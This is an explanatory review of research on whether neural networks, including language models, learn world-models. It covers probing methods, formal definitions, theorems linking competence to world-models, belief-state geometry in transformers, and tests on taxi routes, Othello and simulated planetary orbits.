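# Justifying learned AI world-models and their notions of reliable output

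## What a learned world-model is and what it would take to justify one

A world-model is a predictive system's internal representation of the state of whatever produced the system's data. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Researchers now ask whether neural networks develop such models through training alone. This matters because people rely on these networks in situations that nobody has checked. There is more reason to expect a network to be right in a new case if it tracks the state of the world than if it has only absorbed surface regularities of its training data.

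### Networks, activations and probes

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine them using adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made that token more probable, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Neither training nor generation refers to truth or to anything outside the text.

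Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes between its input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, and they are about as hard to read directly. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To probe for verb tense, the researcher would collect activations for a few thousand sentences, fit a weighted sum that is high for the past tense and low for the present, and test the same weights on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with interventions, in which they change an activation while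 the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the activation has the supposed meaning.

Many results in this field are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a score meant to be higher for positive cases than for negative ones, the AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs, so if five are in the right order, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the score ranks negatives above positives more often than the reverse.

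A hallucination is a fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported. Whether an output is false depends on the reference it is checked against, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. If the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse, so the answer "Haruki Murakami" is a hallucination. For a summary, the reference is the source document, regardless of the facts outside it. Liu and colleagues attribute all hallucination to inaccurate internal world-modelling. But their formal test only compares the output's claims with the reference, and a network could also make a false claim despite having an accurate representation, if it doesn't use it.

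### Two routes from the world to the model

"World model" has meant many things, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set out to give the term a meaning that experiments can test. They begin with a world W, which can be anything that has states. An observation function α turns the state of the world into an input X. The network computes an output Y from X by way of its activations Z. So far this describes any network at all. The activations contain a world-model M if two more functions exist: φ, which maps the world straight to M, and g, which reads M off the activations. The two routes from W to M must agree:

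φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world,

where f₁ is the part of the network that runs from the input to the activations.

Their example is a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room containing the robot, and M is the robot's place on a simple floor plan. Suppose the robot stands a metre from the east wall. On the direct route (φ), a person with a tape measure marks that spot on the plan. On the other route, the robot's camera takes a picture, the control network turns it into activations, and g converts those activations into a spot on the plan. If the two spots match wherever the robot stands, the network contains a world-model of its position.

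Li and colleagues apply the same scheme to a real case, the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network they had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One number among the network's activations tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

| | Robot vacuum | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World W | the living room | reviewers and their emotions |
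| Observation α | the camera | writing and collecting reviews |
| Input X | an image | review text |
| Output Y | signals to the motors | the next character |
| Model M | position on a floor plan | the writer's sentiment |
| φ, from W to M | marking the plan by hand | a human label |
| g, from Z to M | a simple function of the activations | reading off one neuron |

Real networks never satisfy such an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation and let the context determine what counts as good. A network that roughly meets the definition may therefore rely on a mixture of a world-model and unrelated rules of thumb, as later work found for Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues also ask only that the network represent the current state, whereas Craik's organism used its model to try out actions.

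### Ruling out trivial cases

Without further limits, the definition is trivial to satisfy, because one could choose any g, call its output M, and define φ as whatever makes the routes agree. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. g is usually linear, which makes it a linear probe. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, they accept any φ that a person can understand and compute, and they admit that this class is vague.

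The reading function g has to be limited because a complicated one can build the model itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) took short stories in which people carry objects from room to room, recorded a language model's activations at the end of each sentence, and tried to recover where every object was. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A small neural decoder reached 46.2% by predicting each person's location and each object's holder, then applying a fixed rule that a held object goes where its holder goes. When Liu let this decoder carry its estimates forward from one sentence to the next, updating them at each event, accuracy rose to 98.1%. The activations were the same throughout, so the additional 52 points came from the decoder's own updates, and the high figure is poor evidence that the language model had kept track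 of the objects.

A second kind of triviality lies in the data. If a simple function could already read M off the input X, finding M in the activations doesn't show that the network has done anything. Li and colleagues therefore call a world-model "learned" only if no such function of the input exists. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Counts of how often words occur near each other in a large body of text already contain a rough linear map of geography, since places in the same region share languages, institutions and neighbours. Li and colleagues make a similar point about physical systems, using a theorem of Floris Takens. For a system with n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity is generally enough to reconstruct the whole hidden state. A network trained on such readings might seem to have discovered the system's dynamics when they were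 already in its input.

On those grounds, Li and colleagues doubted Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this doubt on the same places by replacing the activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words occur together. It measured R², the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe accounts for. Probes on the static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79.

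The network's layers evidently add something, but most of the gain comes from putting places in the right country. A guesser who knew only each place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's ordering correlates only weakly with the true one (0.35 for latitude). A high probe score reported without such a baseline is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a map. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world-models, and his comparison leaves out causal evidence.

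The output can make a world-model trivial too. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry must represent sentiment somewhere, because the task demands it. Li and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for a world-model that no simple function could read off the output. (Others use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly in training, which is a different idea.)

None of these conditions yet connects M to what the network does. Activations have so many dimensions that a linear function can often pick out some feature of the world that later layers don't use. A world-model is "causal" if its value predicts some varying aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. Causal completeness is realistic for toy networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic. The sentiment neuron is causal, because the network wrote positive reviews when Radford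 and colleagues held the neuron at one value and negative reviews when they held it at another. It is not causally complete, because it cannot determine the next character on its own.

Li and colleagues add that a world-model may be "local", operating only on part of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world-models at best. If so, evidence gathered in one domain does not apply to another without a new test.

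### Why good behaviour is not enough

This definition depends on what is inside the network, whereas others depend only on its outputs. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, for example, test whether a network's outputs are consistent with the true rules of a world. Li and colleagues object to output-only definitions using the example of a lookup table that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves along with the resulting board. The table predicts the next board perfectly, but they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

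For tic-tac-toe, it arguably doesn't matter how a system produces its answers, because the table is complete and a person who only wanted correct boards could trust it entirely. It matters when a world is too large to list. Tests then cover only a small fraction of cases, and two systems with identical scores may give different answers on the rest, depending on how each works. Behaviour can show that a network has been right, and we look inside it to learn whether it was right for a reason that will hold in new cases.

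### Match, use and limits

A network with an accurate model of the world may still have no model of its own reliability, meaning nothing that separates the predictions it has grounds for from those it does not. One example is DreamerV3, a system that learns to simulate an agent's surroundings so that the agent can practise in the simulation. Engineers call the simulator a "world model", though Li and colleagues note that such a module need not contain a world model in their sense. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that DreamerV3's prediction formula amounts to claiming equal evidence for every transition, including those absent from its training data.

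Wen and colleagues then trained DreamerV3 in a maze, opened a door that had been shut throughout training, and checked whether the model's uncertainty was higher in the new room. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, scored an AUROC of 0.31. The new room had familiar walls, so the predictions there were sharp and entropy ranked the room as more familiar than the old corridors. Reversing the score would not solve the problem in general, because the same measure reached 0.75 on another simulator, and only a test could show which direction was right for each. When they changed the training so that the claimed evidence depended on experience, the AUROC on DreamerV3 rose to 0.77. That is useful, but it still means that nearly a quarter of the pairs of new and familiar observations are ranked in the wrong order.

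Anyone who wants to rely on a network in a case no one has checked has to ask whether its representation matches the world, whether the network uses that representation, and whether anything in the network or its output shows where the network fails.

A model can represent the structure of its environment accurately without using that representation to produce its answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an arbitrary word to each square of a hidden grid and gave open-weight language models the sequence of words along a long walk over it. The models' activations came to mirror the grid's layout. But when the models had to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples and apply it to a new word, they reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid, though some exceeded 75% when the prompt spelled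 out the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when a probe can read it but the network's answer does not depend on it.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added worked examples from other grids to the prompt, which increased the models' use of their representation of the hidden grid without improving its match to that grid. Probes recovered the hidden grid no better than before, but the models answered more accurately, and erasing the grid from their activations did more damage than it had without the examples.

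A system's use of a representation does not guarantee that the representation matches the world either. If the vacuum cleaner's camera is tilted, the position encoded in its activations will be wrong, but that position will still control the motors. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding treats the possibility of such error as part of what it is to represent something, and gives the example of a grammar-checking network that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. An intervention on that network could show convincingly that it relies on its representation of parts of speech, even though that reliance causes the mistake in this sentence.

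DreamerV3 shows that a system can predict its surroundings well but give no usable warning when they change. Conversely, a lookup table that holds half the games of tic-tac-toe and returns "no entry" for the others signals its limits perfectly but has no model of the game.

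## What theorems say about prediction and world-models

If a theorem guaranteed that every sufficiently capable system has a world-model, good performance would be enough to show that a system has one, without looking inside the network. The best-known attempt at such a theorem is the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof supports a much weaker claim. As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), a fixed rule from states to actions counts as a model in the proof, even if it prescribes the same action everywhere. Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. They presented an earlier version at the ICML conference as *General agents need world models*.

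### What competent action requires

Richens and colleagues define a "world model" as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability P that the next state will be s′ for each state s and action a. This definition is more demanding than Li and colleagues' in one respect, since it covers what would happen next as well as the current state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. The transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. Goals are chains of subgoals such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then in the next step turn on the dishwasher", and a goal may offer several chains as alternatives. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the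 longest chain. The failure rate δ measures competence: on every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. Given all this, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.7, a goal depth of n = 101 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best possible one, the maximum error is 0.20 at the same depth and 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. Greater depth can therefore offset a high failure rate. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may behave exactly as if a one-in-a-thousand accident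 could never happen.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it with probability 0.7, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to infer it from the agent's choices. The researcher gives the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives. The researcher then repeats the question for different values of r.

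| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches at r = 7, the median number of openings, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The researcher never has to push the door. An agent with δ = 0.4 may pick the worse alternative if that alternative's chance of success is at least 60% of the better one's. That allows a mistake at r = 7 but not at 6 or 8, so the agent switches at 7 or 8 and the estimate is 0.7 or 0.8. More pushes give a finer estimate.

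Agents that pursue only one-step goals are exempt. An agent that has to open a door on its next move needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. If pushing works with probability 0.7 and kicking with probability 0.5, it should push, and it should also push if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent whose choices are optimal for such goals whatever value a transition probability takes, so nobody could recover the probability from those choices.

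They also tested the method where the assumptions fail, by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

The agent "contains" a world-model in the sense that somebody can estimate one by combining many of its answers, each of which supplies one bit. A table listing the best first action for every goal would serve the researcher just as well as a network. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world-model, because its choices depend on its activations. That is right for the activations on all the goals taken together, but the theorem doesn't require the number 0.7 to be present in the activations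 on any single run, or to be readable there by a linear probe. They say they draw no conclusion about whether the agent plans with the model.

### Random choices, average performance and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the proof to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could answer every either-or goal by flipping a coin and reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, it also replaces the original goals, which join a huge number of alternative sequences, with goals that join only two (the door opens r times in a row, or it stays shut s times in a row).

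The proof also covers an agent that cannot see which state it is in, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, and knowledge matters only for the first action, the bet. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without receiving any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

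Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced competence on every goal with average competence over a set of test bets, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. Simple bets reveal little about an event's probability, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same choice. But if the agent can choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, the chance at which it switches reveals the event's probability.

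Nayebi's results extend to memory. Suppose two equally common histories end in the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance of following one and a 20% chance of following the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred can win 80% of its bets, while an agent with the same memory after either history wins half, however it bets. Good average performance therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such histories whenever the tests include them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the corresponding question for an agent that isn't told which task or environment it faces, so any information about the world has to be in its memory.

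### Tracking a hidden state

A language model predicts text without pursuing a goal, and the text is only a trace of whatever produced it. The one-step exemption doesn't apply directly, because the model outputs a full set of probabilities rather than only a choice. Computational mechanics is the theory that fits this case. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

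Suppose a factory machine is either good or worn, and an observer sees only whether each part the machine makes passes inspection. A good machine's parts fail 10% of the time, and a worn machine's parts fail 60% of the time. After each part, the machine changes condition with probability 20%, because it wears out or somebody repairs it. The observer initially thinks there is a 50% probability that the machine is worn.

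The first part is bad. The probability that the machine was worn and made a bad part was 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the probability that it was good and made a bad part was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the machine was worn, given the bad part, is therefore 0.30/0.35, or 86%. Its condition may change before it makes the next part, so the probability that it is worn then is 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2, or 71%. The probability that the next part is bad is now 46%, up from 35% for the first.

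The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, which the literature calls the belief state. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that a source in one state emits the symbol x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total chance of seeing x. For a failed part, the row for a good machine is (0.08, 0.02) and the row for a worn one is (0.12, 0.48). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.10, 0.25), and dividing by 0.35 gives 71% for "worn" again.

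The order of the observations matters. A failure followed by a pass leaves the probability of "worn" at 52%, and a pass followed by a failure leaves it at 67%. A predictor that only counted failures would give both histories the same forecast, so its forecasts would be less accurate than they could be.

Two histories can imply the same chances for the next symbol but different chances for a later one. A predictor that merged them would lose a distinction it needs later, so an optimal predictor must separate all histories that imply different chances for any possible future. For recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in a single state, this is a theorem. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call the implication "much less obvious" for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and tested it by experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their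 Residual Stream*.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources whose hidden states they had designed, so they could compute the correct belief state for every input. The first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that sum to one, which correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the triangle reproduced that fractal, which appeared gradually during training. The fractal also appeared on held-out inputs when the researchers fitted the map to a fifth of the data, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

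This is not yet strong evidence by Li and colleagues' standard, because the correct next-symbol probabilities for Mess3 already mirror the arrangement of the belief states. The second source, RRXOR, is a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

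The transformer separated them anyway. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of those states, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for 31%. No single layer contained the whole arrangement, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to recover it. The theory doesn't imply that a linear map should work. A researcher has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks use these representations to make their predictions.

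Later work modifies the picture of a transformer as a small ideal observer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the intermediate layers' departures from the ideal geometry to the parallel processing of all positions by attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a source from five independent hidden processes and gave the network only a single combined symbol at each step. Tracking the joint state would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately would take 10. The network's activations settled into about 11 dimensions. They then replaced a share of the symbols with random ones, which makes the processes dependent on each other to an observer, so tracking them separately loses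 information. The networks still adopted the separate form first and expanded into more dimensions only later in training, if at all. A network's world-model can thus be neatly organised but wrong about how the parts of the world are related.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looks for this kind of structure in a language model trained on ordinary text. It searches the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or pyramid. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the model's output better than any single feature did, on at least one of two kinds of sample. Going by the values Levinson reports, none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Interventions also supported the belief-state reading in only one of the five groups, which seems to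 follow grammatical person. It scored 0.42, against up to 0.36 for the random groups. The margin is small, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Nobody has the correct belief states for natural text to compare with.

### Worlds that produce the same observations

Even perfect belief tracking does not determine what the beliefs are about. Suppose that in one factory a worn machine always has a worn belt, while in a second it is equally likely to have a worn belt or a worn bearing. In both factories, either fault causes 60% of parts to fail and has a 20% chance of being repaired after each part. The records of passes and failures then follow the same probabilities in both factories, however long they run. But after one failure, the correct probability that the belt is worn is 71% in the first factory and 36% in the second. A network trained only on the records could not learn which probability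 is right, although a mechanic would need to know this to order the right part.

Shai and colleagues note that, in general, infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same observable process. They expect a network to represent the smallest sufficient mechanism, which here is a two-state machine with no belt or bearing. That mechanism may not resemble anything in the world. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that no finite classical mechanism of the usual kind can generate, but that have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum states or a generalisation of it. The networks represented beliefs over the compact description, although nothing about the data was physically quantum. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers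 and Elliott, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding whether two such models produce the same observable behaviour. If they do, observations cannot determine which is correct.

Predictions conditional on earlier text can also leave out how common each kind of sequence is. For example, suppose a source prints either all A's, with probability θ, or all B's. After the first letter, the rest is certain, whatever θ is. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) describes a family of processes that have identical tables of conditional predictions but differ in how common each kind of sequence is.

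Acting can reveal differences between worlds that look identical to an observer. Replacing the belt would cure every worn machine in the first factory and only half of them in the second. But even an agent's complete set of transition probabilities may not show what causes what. If a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, those probabilities can be the same whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp. The difference shows only when someone disconnects one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the old one. Two worlds that looked identical in the training data can also behave differently once the environment changes.

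### Learning the rules from valid examples

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) contrasts two theorems about learning only which sequences the world allows, such as the legal games of chess. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can always recover such rules exactly from samples. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can still come to generate only valid sequences.

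Gold's learner sees valid strings from an unknown language and names a language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right language. Suppose the candidates are "strings of at most k a's", for every number k, and "strings of any number of a's". Take a learner that succeeds on every finite candidate. An adversary can show it "a" until it answers k = 1, then add "aa" until it answers k = 2, and so on. The examples eventually include every string of a's, but the learner never stops changing its answer. So no learner succeeds on every candidate, although they are all regular languages, the simplest kind that computer scientists study.

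Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the learner only to produce new strings that belong to the language, which is easier than identifying the language. For example, suppose the valid numbers are the multiples of some unknown k, and the examples so far are 12 and 18. Then k could be 1, 2, 3 or 6. The learner can safely output 24 without knowing which, because multiples of 6 are valid in all four cases. But a learner that keeps to multiples of 6 will miss some valid numbers, such as 20 if k is 2.

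Gold's theorem thus rules out a general guarantee that training on examples yields the exact rules, though it allows exact learning when there are fewer candidates or when someone also labels invalid examples. Under the 2024 theorem, a learner can become sound, meaning that it never produces a continuation the true rules forbid. The theorem doesn't show when the learner has reached that point or imply that ordinary training gets there (none of the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained was sound). It also assumes that every example is valid, which can be true of a collection of games but isn't true of internet text treated as a source of true statements.

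### Networks that are neither optimal nor fully tested

The theorems support the claim that if a real network performs well on long tasks whose outcome depends on some feature of its surroundings, its behaviour must carry information about that feature. This condition is hard to establish, because the failure rate δ compares an agent with the best possible one, and for open-ended work nobody can calculate how well the best possible agent would do. Real environments also change, and they contain irreversible steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, that violate the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

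Suboptimal performance is a less serious problem than the choice of tests. Nayebi's bounds weaken gradually as average performance drops, and in Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments the belief states became more accurate as the networks' predictions improved. But Nayebi writes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals", so a high benchmark score is evidence only about the distinctions the benchmark requires. For example, a coding agent that has only worked in disposable test environments could earn a perfect score without representing whether a database is real.

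None of these results provides a warning when the learned model itself is wrong. A belief state measures uncertainty about the world's hidden state, assuming the world still works as it did in training. Suppose the observer of the factory machine sees a hundred failures in a row. Under the learned rules, the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰, so something else must have broken. But the update rule settles on a 77% probability that the machine is "worn" and a 49% chance that the next part will fail.

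## Testing a model's behaviour against a world whose rules are known

The theorems do not establish whether a particular trained network has the right world-model. Nobody can check this directly for a network trained on ordinary text either, because nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern the world the text describes. Researchers therefore use worlds whose rules are fully known. They train a network on sequences of moves in a board game, turns through a city or positions of a simulated planet, without giving it the rules, and compare its continuations with what the rules allow. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose because its notation records games unambiguously and a program can work out the exact position after every move.

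The usual score is how often the network's top choice for the next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the rules completely if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a model can get nearly every next move right without any model of the world. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and the "model" picks a column at random. Each column contains between 0 and 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and any pick on those boards is legal.

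The random picker's shortcoming shows up only later in the game. On a grid with six rows, two games might be identical except that the first column holds two disks in one and three in the other. Every column is open in both games, so the legal next moves are the same. But if players drop four more disks into the first column, the fourth fits only in the game where the column held two. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states of such a world, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

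### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. In the compression test, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take two sequences that lead to different states and check whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

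The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. They took pickup and drop-off points from real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" routes), and a third on random walks. Two taxis heading for the same restaurant might reach the same corner by different streets, and the same turns are legal for both from there.

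The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost all their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the network's turn with a random legal one, and the network continued from there.

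| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because it suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to stop the network from completing a route. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes would contain no detour. That is almost exactly the share the network completed.

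Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. Random errors on top of a correct map therefore do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

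The two sequence tests are harsher than the detour test. A network trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it will do badly on a test of legality partly because it learned to predict something else. The tests also count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each of its turns a probability of at least 1%, so probabilities of 0.9% after one route and 1.1% after another count as a disagreement. The network trained on random walks failed half its compression tests but completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were overridden, so a low compression score alone is a poor guide to how much trouble a network will have in practice.

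Changing the training can help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several steps ahead, which makes the activations for histories that share a future more similar. In a toy world with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, this method alone also strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues added a training term that ties each prediction to the network's actual activations at the later step. This reduced the illegal shortcuts and made the networks more robust to disturbances on the Manhattan routes.

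### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network might also predict one kind of output well without learning anything that carries over to another. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would appear from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same predictions but also applied to cannonballs and tides (MIT, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, 2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had also moved from predicting them to learning more general laws like Newton's.

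Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the network was following, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's outputs.

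The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that looks up the most similar known cases. The program then recovered the correct law all five times, so the data were sufficient.

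Vafa and colleagues call the general method an "inductive bias probe", although it does not read activations. To test a network on the board game Othello, they give every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled move sequences, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. A board that the network hasn't seen labelled has no right label, but two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84), and it was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

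That fits a network that has learned just enough about the board to choose a legal move. But their transfer results are more favourable. When they fine-tuned transformers to tell whether black or white had more tiles, the one already trained on games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that wasn't. The game-trained transformer must have carried over some usable information about the board.

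The meaning of the orbit result is also disputed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to keep errors from building up. When a network received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

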